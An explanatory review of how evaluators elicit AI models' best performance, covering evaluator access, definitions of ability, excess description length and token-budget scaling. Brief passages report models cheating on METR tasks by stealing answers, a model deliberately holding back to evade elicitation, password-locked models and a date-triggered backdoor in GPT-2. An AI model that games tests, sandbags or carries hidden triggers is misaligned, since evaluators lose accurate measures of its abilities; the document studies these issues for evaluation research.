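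Short testing periods remained common after o1. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is long enough for UK AISI's quick automated tests, but not for the weeks of work it would want after a worrying result.

Evaluators often have limited access as well as limited time. With what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, they can send prompts to a model and read its answers, but cannot inspect its internal workings or fine-tune it. They therefore cannot carry out the first step of METR's guidelines unless the developer does it for them. Developers have reasons to be cautious about wider access, which could leak trade secrets or ways round the safeguards, and which takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues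 think that companies can manage most of these problems, for example with an interface that lets evaluators run certain tests on the model's internals without receiving the weights. They also propose three levels of access to give the word "appropriate" in the EU code a definite meaning. The lowest is black-box access with little information, and the highest includes fine-tuning and comprehensive information about the model.

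Better access would not help much if evaluators lacked the staff time to use it. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models are public, so anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune them. When METR tested models from both companies in June 2025, it spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each model. It acknowledged that another scaffold might work much better than the one it used.

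### Whether the developer knows a better method

Even with more time, an outside team may not find a technique that the developer already uses. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, which METR did not independently verify. The assurance resembles the declaration that METR's guidelines require of evaluators, and it has the same limit, since OpenAI could be honest and still have missed a better method.

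In its own tests, METR estimated that the model had a 50 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, a length METR calls the model's time horizon. It then tried Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and got an estimate of less than an hour. The two sets of tasks were not identical, but METR thought Codex would also do worse in a direct comparison, perhaps because OpenAI had designed it for a different way of working. So a developer's own scaffold is not always the best one for testing its model.

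METR also read many failed runs of an earlier version of the model and identified seven tasks with problems, such as unclear instructions or a need for tools the agent lacked. Without those tasks, the time horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this correction is biased because METR had looked for broken tasks only among the failures, so a task that was too easy by mistake would have stayed in. The correction was also small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate, which ranged from 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

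METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't estimate how close its elicitation came to the model's best performance. Cheating had made the scores unreliable, so METR relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also thought the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats. If so, some of the cheating was a failure of elicitation. A model that stole the answer to a task might have done the task honestly if given a different instruction, and METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure would then understate its ability.

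### Academic papers that test older models

Safety evaluators at least try to find a model's best performance. Academic researchers who test AI in medicine, law or education often do not, and readers may take their results as evidence of what AI in general can do. The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, first published in May 2026, measures how far the models in such papers trailed the best model available to the public at the time of the test. It uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5.

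That figure is uncertain because 18.4 per cent of the full-text papers say when the researchers ran their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the other dates. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report their dates may also be more careful in other ways, so the gap for the other papers could well be larger.

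The audit covers two problems, only one of which better elicitation can fix. The first is testing an old or cheap model, because no prompt will turn its weights into those of the best model available. The second, which is fixable, is testing a good model with a bare prompt, no tools and its reasoning switched off. When both happen, the losses can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this by supposing that nine separate shortcomings each leave 90 per cent of the performance, so that together they leave 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. They note that real shortcomings interact, and that a strength in one part of a setup can make up for a weakness in another.

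Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of the papers' abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a whole rather than the particular models tested. They invent an example in which GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, does badly at diagnosing patients without any tools. The study's abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper repeats it, and a doctor reasonably believes it. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model and a better setup.

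## When success shows the model's own ability

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can translate single French words into English, and pastes a French–English dictionary into the prompt. If the model gets nearly every word right, its score is a valid lower bound on *C*, the true maximum, for any budget that covers the dictionary. But it would be odd to conclude that the model knows French, since the same prompt would work on a model that had never seen French but could look words up.

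Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, use this example to separate exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not itself effectively provide the capability, gets the model to exhibit it. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains the dictionary is not. Greenblatt and colleagues call this account informal and say they know of no rigorous one. It leaves out fine-tuning, whereas the Codex definition allows fine-tuning on limited data. An ability that a little fine-tuning would bring out therefore does not count, even though anyone with the weights could fine-tune the model to use it.

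Fine-tuning, like a prompt, can give a model an ability it lacked. For example, it could teach GPT-2 to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. In his Redwood Research essay, Clymer describes a partial remedy, which is to train the model on different tasks from those in the test so that the training cannot directly teach what the test measures. But this creates a problem if the model might be holding back on purpose. Suppose the developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to the test. If the model holds back only on colluding with other AI systems, and that task falls in the test half, the training does nothing to stop it from holding back, and the developer may wrongly conclude that it cannot collude.

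For someone worried about misuse, it may not matter much whether an ability comes from the model or from a resource such as a dictionary. A user who has both can translate French words either way. The source does matter for judging what the model adds, because somebody who already has full instructions for making a weapon gains little from a model that repeats them. It also matters for prediction, because success that came from the dictionary will not extend to words the dictionary lacks.

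### Success by coincidence

In 2024, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin gave a more careful account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They begin with what they take to be the working assumption of machine learning researchers, which they call the "orthodox" analysis. It holds that a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Background conditions include the prompt, the way text is cut into tokens, the rule for choosing each next token, and even the random seed that fixes the outcome. They correspond to the setup *e* in the formula for capability, except that the formula treats fine-tuning as part of the setup, while Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model.

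Taking a maximum over setups is a quantitative version of the orthodox analysis. It measures how high the success rate gets under the best conditions, while the orthodox analysis requires only that this rate be high enough.

Harding and Sharadin agree with part of this. They borrow Noam Chomsky's distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is what a person is able to do, and performance, which is what the person does on a given occasion. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may get them wrong in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. A poor prompt may similarly hide a model's ability, and so can a poor way of splitting text into tokens. Models scored significantly higher on a set of abstract puzzles after researchers changed only how the text was split, which is very unlikely to have taught the models anything.

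Competence in this sense is a property of the model's weights and stays the same whoever runs the test. *C* differs slightly because it is the best performance somebody can elicit within a given budget, and it rises with that budget.

Reliable success can be a coincidence, which is a problem for the orthodox analysis. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token from its vocabulary with equal probability. UNIFORM could by chance write any answer that a real model writes, but we wouldn't say that it can therefore do what the real model does.

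Requiring the model to succeed reliably rules out most lucky successes, as does using an expected score in *C*. But if testers try many setups and keep the best one, it may have scored well by luck, so they need to test it again on new questions.

New questions do not expose every coincidence. If the forgeries in a collection happen to be worn, Kevin might really be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, and he would do just as well on new vases from the same collection. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Harding and Sharadin recount that researchers traced much of its success to three rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples built to defeat these rules. Memorisation is another source of coincidence. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard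 set of cause-and-effect questions that researchers had been using to study its reasoning.

Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct. Or suppose the user tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57. Neither answer is evidence that the model can add. No sensible tester would use such a prompt, but a program that searches for high-scoring prompts might keep one if enough of the practice questions had the answer 57.

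### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. They define a model as able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across the test questions, the model's output succeeds if the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing the task. In short, the model succeeds if it "tries", though they do not claim that it has intentions. The definition assumes that the testers have already settled how to generate questions and what counts as success.

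They propose a behavioural test for trying. The model counts as trying to do the task if both of these are true:

- its output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task;
- its output stays the same when the input changes in a way that does not matter to the task.

A tester can check whether a model is trying to add 23 and 34 by changing the prompt. If it is, its answer will change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. A model told to output 57 fails this test because it will still output 57 after 23 becomes 24. A model told to pick a random number will probably fail too, because its answer will probably change when only the wording does. A model that consistently gives 56 for 23 + 34 and 57 for 24 + 34 passes the test, so it is trying to add even though its answers are wrong.

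This leads to a procedure for evaluation:

1. Settle how to test the ability, and generate many questions.
2. Put each question to the model under several different sets of background conditions.
3. Check every output with a test of trying that was chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that fail.
4. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions it tried. If there is no such set, it lacks the ability.

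Discarding outputs can raise or lower a model's score. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, but it recited ten of those answers from its training data and repeats them even when testers change the numbers in the questions. Discarding those ten leaves 50 correct answers out of 90, or about 56 per cent. If the model also refused 20 questions, discarding those as well leaves 50 out of 70, or about 71 per cent.

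The procedure can also discard genuine mistakes. A weak model might answer 57 to "23 + 34" and 56 to "23 plus 34". Because its answer changes with the wording, the test counts it as not trying, when it may just be bad at adding. If many of its mistakes are like this, its success rate on the remaining questions will overstate its ability. Language models are often sensitive to wording, so this could happen often.

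Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one way to apply their definition, and list other weaknesses. When the task is translation, almost any change to the input may matter, so testers have few irrelevant changes to try. No behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that always lead to the same outputs. Harding and Sharadin suggest testers may sometimes have to look inside the model to see what it is computing.

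The dictionary is a harder case than the instruction to output 57. Harding and Sharadin want their condition to exclude prompts from which the model merely repeats information. But with the dictionary in its prompt, the model's output changes when the French word changes and stays the same when the tester rephrases the request, so the model seems to be trying to translate.

The tester could remove the dictionary, which leaves the question itself unchanged, and see whether the answers get worse. But by that standard, an instruction to reason step by step would also count as supplying the ability whenever the answers got worse without it. The tester could also alter the dictionary, following Harding and Sharadin's advice to find changes that separate rival explanations. If the tester changes the entry for *chien* from "dog" to "table" and the model answers "table", it is using the dictionary,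 but it might still know French and be deferring to the entry it was given. Someone still has to decide which parts of a prompt help a model use its ability and which parts replace it. The behavioural test offers little guidance on this beyond the word "reasonable".

### Abilities that a model never tries to use

Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether "she can" means "she would, if she tried". Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces the modern version to G. E. Moore, who suggested in 1912 that a person can do something, in the sense relevant to free will, provided she would do it if she chose to. Later writers replaced choosing with trying, partly because people do many things without first choosing to.

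Defining ability in terms of trying raised new problems. A tennis professional may play worse by trying too hard, and an asteroid can cause a mass extinction even though it is unable to try. Harding and Sharadin mostly avoid the second problem because their notion of trying requires only a certain pattern in the outputs, not a mind.

The most famous counterexample comes from Keith Lehrer. Someone offers Larry a bowl of red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them and cannot bring himself to try to take one. If he did try, he would succeed. The conditional analysis therefore implies that Larry can take a red sweet, although it seems he can't.

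Harding and Sharadin recognise that this could happen with a model. Suppose a developer's training against hate speech worked so well that no prompt ever led the model to attempt any. It would be natural to say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. They are unsure whether that conditional is definitely true or false of a model, since they mean so little by "trying". If this case does cause trouble for their account, they would borrow a repair that Mandelkern and colleagues published in 2017. On the repaired account, an agent can do something only if some action is practically available to it and, if it tried that action, it would usually do the thing in question. For a language model, an action is more available the more probable the model makes the texts that would carry it out. Kittle argues that the repair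 does not escape Lehrer's objection.

Evaluators who use *C* state a budget, so they do not have to settle this. For the model that no prompt can get to produce hate speech, *C* is zero if the budget covers only prompts, but may be high if it also covers a short training run.

Harding and Sharadin keep the maximum, since they recommend finding the conditions under which each model succeeds most, but they add a filter on which successes count. The filter also changes the score from a success rate among all questions to a success rate among attempts. A model that attempts only the ten easiest sums out of 100, and gets them all right, scores 100 per cent. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about ability when a model tries only a narrow range of questions, but they do not say how narrow is too narrow. A test report can avoid the problem by giving both the ordinary score and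 the number of successes that passed the filter.

Whether to use the filter depends on the purpose of the test. If the tester wants to know how a model will do on new problems, memorised answers should not count. If the tester is worried that the model will give somebody a working recipe for a poison, it doesn't matter whether the model memorised the recipe or worked it out. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing a general ability from an ability in a particular setting. If Kevin had memorised every vase that one auctioneer sells, he would be useful only to that auctioneer.

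### Measuring how much the training put in

Harding and Sharadin argue that elicitation can raise a score in two ways. Examples in a prompt may get the model to try the right task, while an instruction to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Fine-tuning might do either, and it might also teach the model something it did not know. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and the original training. They take success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of computing needed.

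Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure information instead of computing. Their method applies to fine-tuning on examples with known answers. Before the model trains on an example, it assigns some probability *p* to the correct answer. Its loss on that example, measured in bits, is log₂(1/*p*). If it gives the correct answer a probability of 1/16, the loss is 4 bits. If the probability is 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. The excess description length of a training run on *n* examples is

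EDL = (ℓ₁ − *L*) + (ℓ₂ − *L*) + … + (ℓₙ − *L*)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model first trains on it, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. Each term is the amount by which the model was still worse at that point than it would eventually become.

Two models could each train on 100 examples and reduce their loss from 4 bits to 1 bit. A tester who looked only at the scores before and after training would see no difference between them.

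- One model drops from 4 bits to 1 after a single example. Its excess is 3 bits on that example and zero on the other 99, which makes a total of 3 bits.
- The other model improves evenly, by 0.03 bits per example. Its excess is 3 bits on the first example, 2.97 on the second, and so on down to 0.03 on the last. The total is 151.5 bits.

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with a story about Alice and Bob, who have the same untrained model and the same questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using the model's predictions to encode them in fewer bits, and after each answer they both train their copies in the same way. When one answer is enough to train the model, she sends 103 bits in total. The trained model would need 100 bits to encode 100 new answers, so the other 3 bits went into improving the model. When learning is gradual, she sends 251.5 bits,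 of which 151.5 went into improving the model.

A small total suggests that the examples mainly pointed the model to something it could already do, while a large one suggests that they taught it something. If the answers are random, the model can learn nothing from them that helps on new questions, so the expected total is zero however long the training lasts.

The total also grows differently as the number of examples increases. When one example is enough, the total stays at 3 bits, so the average per example falls steadily. For teaching, Donoway and colleagues offer a toy model in which a task consists of many separate facts and the model learns each one the first time it appears. Suppose there are 100 facts, equally likely to come up, and an unknown fact costs 3 bits more than a known one. Their formula then gives these averages:

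| Training examples | Bits per example when one example is enough | Bits per example with 100 facts to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 180 | 0.017 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.30 |

With ten examples, the model has learned at most ten of the facts. It still does badly on new questions, so *L* is high and the excess is small. The average peaks at about 1.8 examples per fact and then falls, because most further examples repeat what the model has already learned.

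### What the experiments found

Donoway and colleagues report this contrast in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with models of one to 14 billion weights. As they added data, the excess per token fell steadily when the training elicited an ability, but rose at first when it taught one. In one experiment, they taught a model a skill such as multiplication before measuring how much information it needed for the target task. That amount fell by a factor of roughly ten to 100, and what had looked like teaching now looked like elicitation. When they shuffled the answers at random, the total dropped to nearly zero.

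*Bits That Count*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, applies the same measure to a wider set of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that a few bits of information from a single example could often elicit much of a model's best performance. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

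Another approach is to limit how much of the model the training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands or tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent of it.

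A hundred 32-bit weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 characters of plain text. A French dictionary wouldn't fit in that space, so if a model learns to translate French when only those weights are trained, most of the vocabulary must already have been in the model. But the rules of long multiplication might just fit, so success after a small change is better evidence of information already in the model for some tasks than for others.

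### Where the measure can mislead

Donoway and colleagues stress that the total depends on the training method as well as the model. If each training step is too small, the loss falls slowly even when the model could have learned everything from one example. The runs that gave 3 bits and 151.5 bits could be runs of the same model on the same data with different step sizes. The formula uses the loss from the first pass through the examples, so if the steps were so small that nearly all the improvement came on later passes, the total would be close to 300 bits. A large total may therefore mean only that the testers chose a poor training method. They would have to look for a more efficient one before concluding that the model needed teaching, much as they have to look for a better setup before concluding that it lacks an ability.

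Counting examples is an even less reliable guide, because one example can carry a lot of information. Donoway and colleagues describe a learner that considers eight rules equally likely and then sees an example that fits only one of them. That example removes all three bits of uncertainty about the rule, which is possible even if the answer is just yes or no. If seven of the rules predict yes and one predicts no, the learner gives "no" a probability of 1/8, so the answer "no" carries three bits. When an answer is a whole computer program, one example may carry far more. So needing only one example does not prove that a model already had the ability.

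A small total can also mean that there was little to learn. Suppose every addition question in the training data and the test has the answer 57. The model would learn this almost at once, so the total would be a few bits, just as it would be if training had elicited an ability to add. Excess description length measures how much a model's predictions improve, and Donoway and colleagues say that it does not reveal how the model makes them. Harding and Sharadin's test would catch this case, because the model would still answer 57 when the numbers in the question changed.

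The case of GPT-2 and its date trigger is harder to classify. The rule is short, and GPT-2 can presumably already recognise a date and write something unpleasant, so the total would probably be small. By that measure, the training elicited the behaviour. But before the training, nothing in the model connected the date to the behaviour, and that connection is what would worry a developer.

The format of the answers can also distort the results. A model may need a few examples to learn that answers should begin with a set phrase, and this quick early gain can hide the slower learning of the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the text that contains the answer. Their analysis does not yet cover training by reward, which evaluators also use for elicitation. It also does not measure what a tester adds through the prompt, so it does not address the original problem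 of the dictionary.

### A matter of degree

The toy model with 100 facts also shows that there is no sharp line between eliciting and teaching. If the model starts with none of the facts, the total approaches 300 bits as the number of examples grows. If it starts with 90, the total approaches 30 bits, and if it starts with 99, 3 bits. In all three cases the average per example rises and then falls, by smaller amounts when the model starts with more facts. For a model that starts with 99 facts, the small total therefore suggests elicitation, while the rise and fall of the average suggests teaching.

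Real tasks are probably often mixed in this way. A model may have learned multiplication tables but not how to carry digits, and the same training run may then elicit the tables and teach the carrying. The abstract of *Bits That Count* allows for this when it refers to the "predominant learning mechanism". The large differences in the experiments show that some cases are clearly elicitation and others clearly teaching, and a tester can often say with some confidence which of the two a training run mostly did. But any exact cut-off between them, whether in bits, examples or computing, would be a convention.

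An evaluator can report the model's score and how much training it needed to reach that score, without fixing a cut-off. For questions of misuse, the source of the training data may matter more than the amount. Anyone can supply 30 bits of multiplication facts, but 30 bits from an unpublished laboratory procedure may be unavailable to almost everyone, even though a model could learn them just as quickly.

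## How far the best score rises with effort and computing

A larger elicitation budget can never lower *C*, the true maximum, but only experiments can show how much it raises *C*. The first estimates covered techniques such as fine-tuning and tool use. Most of the recent estimates cover inference compute, because newer models can make good use of much more of it.

### What early models gained after training

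Different techniques help on different benchmarks, which makes their gains hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted each gain into the increase in training compute that would have produced it. For example, if a model with a calculator does as well as one with five times the training compute and no calculator, the calculator counts as a fivefold increase in training compute.

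One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights whose developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing, so the tools helped more on those tests than a 20-fold increase in training computing would have. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1 per cent as much computing as the original training.

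Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as training with more than five times the compute would, and some as much as training with more than 20 times. The techniques usually required less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. Epoch AI summarises the gains as 5 to 20 times, but some were far outside that range. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions matched a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute on a test of following instructions, but gave no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on scores in other papers, not their own experiments, and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also often narrower than those from extra training. For example, giving a model a calculator doesn't help it answer history questions.

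In experiments published in 2024, METR tested models on 195 fairly easy tasks for agents. With only its pre-training, GPT-4 solved about 5 per cent of them in a basic scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after more training, solved about 30 per cent in the same scaffold. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points, about as much as it got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

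METR then tried to raise the score further with better prompts and tools. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. These changes raised the score by 8 points, to 38 per cent, but the gain was not statistically significant. The earlier figure of 26 points may overstate what OpenAI's training added, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The 8 points may understate what this kind of work can add, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface and left many obvious techniques untried.

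Later work on scaffolds also found little to gain. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent software with METR's own scaffolds. The companies' software did not produce longer time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

In the 2024 experiments, each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and its success rate had levelled off by that limit. Two years later, UK AISI found tasks that models solved only when they could use more tokens, up to a hundred times as many.

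### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

The institute's main study of this, by McFadyen and colleagues, covers 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026. In the main experiment, the researchers tested six of them on five benchmarks. For two hacking benchmarks, they reused earlier results, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

In the main experiment, each model had ten runs at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five of the runs, the scaffold replied only that it had saved the answer. In the other five, it told the model whether the answer was right or how many points it had earned, and a fully correct answer ended the run. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model's own summary replaced the earlier part. A second model stopped the run if three or more submissions in a row were essentially the same.

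The table shows the average gain between the largest budget in common use and the largest in the study. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is the total gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
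| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks done by typing commands | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

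TerminalBench scores seem to rise little only because the benchmark's usual budget was already close to the new one. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work for general readers, starts from a lower budget and reports that raising it from one to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent.

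The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain. The study used only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to between one and two problems, and it varied a lot between models. But on HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest this may be because the answers depend mostly on what a model already knows, because the small model used for grading missed further improvements, or because the scaffold was wrong for the task.

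On most benchmarks, newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They did not always use fewer tokens. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore underrate a new model by more than it did the previous one and make progress look slower than it is.

The score also depends on how a tester divides the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting the ten as a success if any succeeded. Splitting the budget this way raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 per cent, and on HealthBench, with a pass mark set at the median score, from 50 to 78 per cent. The gain was only three to six points on the other three benchmarks, where a run needs a larger budget to make progress. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when their budget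 was split.

### A hundred tries and a checker

Splitting the budget across several runs helps a user only if somebody can tell which run succeeded. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent try. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, in 100 tries, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99 per cent, in 500 tries.

After 500 tries, the user has about five right answers and 495 wrong ones. If the task is to find a password, the user can type in each answer until one works, and will succeed 99 per cent of the time. But if the task is to diagnose a patient and nobody can check the diagnosis, the user has to pick an answer, and a random pick is right 1 per cent of the time, the same as a single try. Taking the most common answer helps only if the wrong answers are so varied that none of them turns up more often than the right one.

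A slightly unreliable checker removes much of the gain from repeated tries. Suppose it accepts every right answer, but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. On each try, the chance of a right answer that passes is 0.01, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. So the first accepted answer is right only about half the time (0.01 / 0.0199). The user's chance of success is about 44 per cent with 100 tries and 50 per cent with 500, and more tries don't raise it further. A graph of success against computing would then show a plateau caused entirely by the checker's errors.

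The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same 1 per cent chance of success. But a model that scores 1 per cent on a benchmark may solve one task in a hundred every time and never solve the others, in which case repeated attempts would not raise its score.

Results from real models fit this picture. In a July review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) quotes figures for AlphaCode, a programming model. Its success rate rose from close to zero on the first try to over 15 per cent with 1,000 tries and over 30 per cent with a million. Programs are easy to test, but some tasks have no automatic checker. For those, METR quotes a 2024 finding by Bradley Brown and colleagues that the common ways of picking an answer stop improving after several hundred samples.

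Repeated tries can be expensive even with a perfect checker. The average cost of a success is the cost of one try divided by its chance of succeeding, so at $10 a try and a 1 per cent chance, a success costs $1,000.

### Why feedback belongs to the setup

A checker can also help during a run by signaling that the model should keep looking. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the scaffold indicated whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without), and there was no statistically clear effect on the other three benchmarks.

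Telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it information about the correct one. If a model hears the result of each submission, it can always answer a five-option multiple-choice question within five tries, even if it knows nothing. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. The remaining questions need a written answer, which is much harder to guess, but being told "wrong" still rules something out. Giving this feedback requires knowing the correct answer, so the elicitation budget should include that knowledge, just as it should include a dictionary in the prompt.

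Whether the budget allows feedback depends on who would be using the model. A hacker can see whether a stolen password opens the account, and a programmer can run tests. But someone asking an expert question usually doesn't know the answer, and the score with feedback then overstates what they would get. *C* can be higher for a budget that includes a checker than for one that does not.

Even the runs without feedback relied on a checker afterwards, because McFadyen and colleagues gave each run credit for its best submission. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, the scores did not change because the models kept their correct answers. In a small pilot, a language model that picked among the submissions recovered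 much of the loss on some benchmarks.

### Hacking tasks at 50 million tokens

Hacking tasks, which have a reliable checker built in, show some of the largest gains. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that the institute and the security company Irregular ran on their private tasks. Until late 2025, a bigger token budget had rarely changed results, because models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. In UK AISI's tests, the models' success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. The models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks needed up to 50 million.

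The institute's later summary gives time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate, a stricter standard than the 50 per cent in METR's figures. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The horizon of one slightly older model rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one.

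UK AISI explains these results partly by the length of the tasks. Across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any model had used to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A model that fails such a task after 2.5 million tokens may have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

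### Bigger tasks or poorer value

If longer tasks need more tokens anyway, a rising curve does not necessarily mean that a model does better on a given task by using more tokens. Researchers disagree about how much of the recent growth in inference compute comes from longer tasks and how much from more reasoning per task.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, studied a METR chart of time horizon against spending in December 2025. Human labour costs about the same per hour for long tasks as for short ones. Each AI agent on the chart was cheap up to a certain task length, and then its curve flattened as further spending extended its time horizon less and less. Ord calculated an hourly cost by dividing the spending by the time horizon. For xAI's Grok 4, the hourly cost was 40 cents at its cheapest point and $13 where its plateau began. For OpenAI's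 o3, it reached $350 at the model's full horizon, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord saw moderate evidence that time horizons were growing partly through unsustainable increases in spending.

The hourly figures are probably too high because Ord divides the spending limit on the chart by the horizon. The same limit applies to every task, so it has to be large enough for tasks much longer than the horizon, where successes help to raise the horizon. Ord also warned that the prices for the OpenAI models were estimates and might be several times too high.

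Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, replied that spending should be judged as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task, rather than as a total. If a model does a task twice as long for twice the money, that fraction stays the same, and progress like that can continue. Greenblatt would use "inference scaling" only for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of the human cost. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, but he illustrated the argument with invented data and did not measure how much progress was of each kind.

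In a comment on the post, Ord wrote that Greenblatt had a point but may have drawn the dividing line in the wrong place. On METR's chart, time horizons at first grew much faster than spending, in some cases roughly as the fifth power of spending, so the early part of the curve was even better than Greenblatt had assumed. Ord also noted that a newer model was not always cheaper than an older one at the same horizon.

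In UK AISI's figures for the frontier, a budget 20 times as large gave a time horizon seven times as long, so the maximum budget per hour of human work rose nearly threefold (20/7). This suggests that, in Greenblatt's terms, much of the extra budget went to bigger tasks and the rest was inference scaling.

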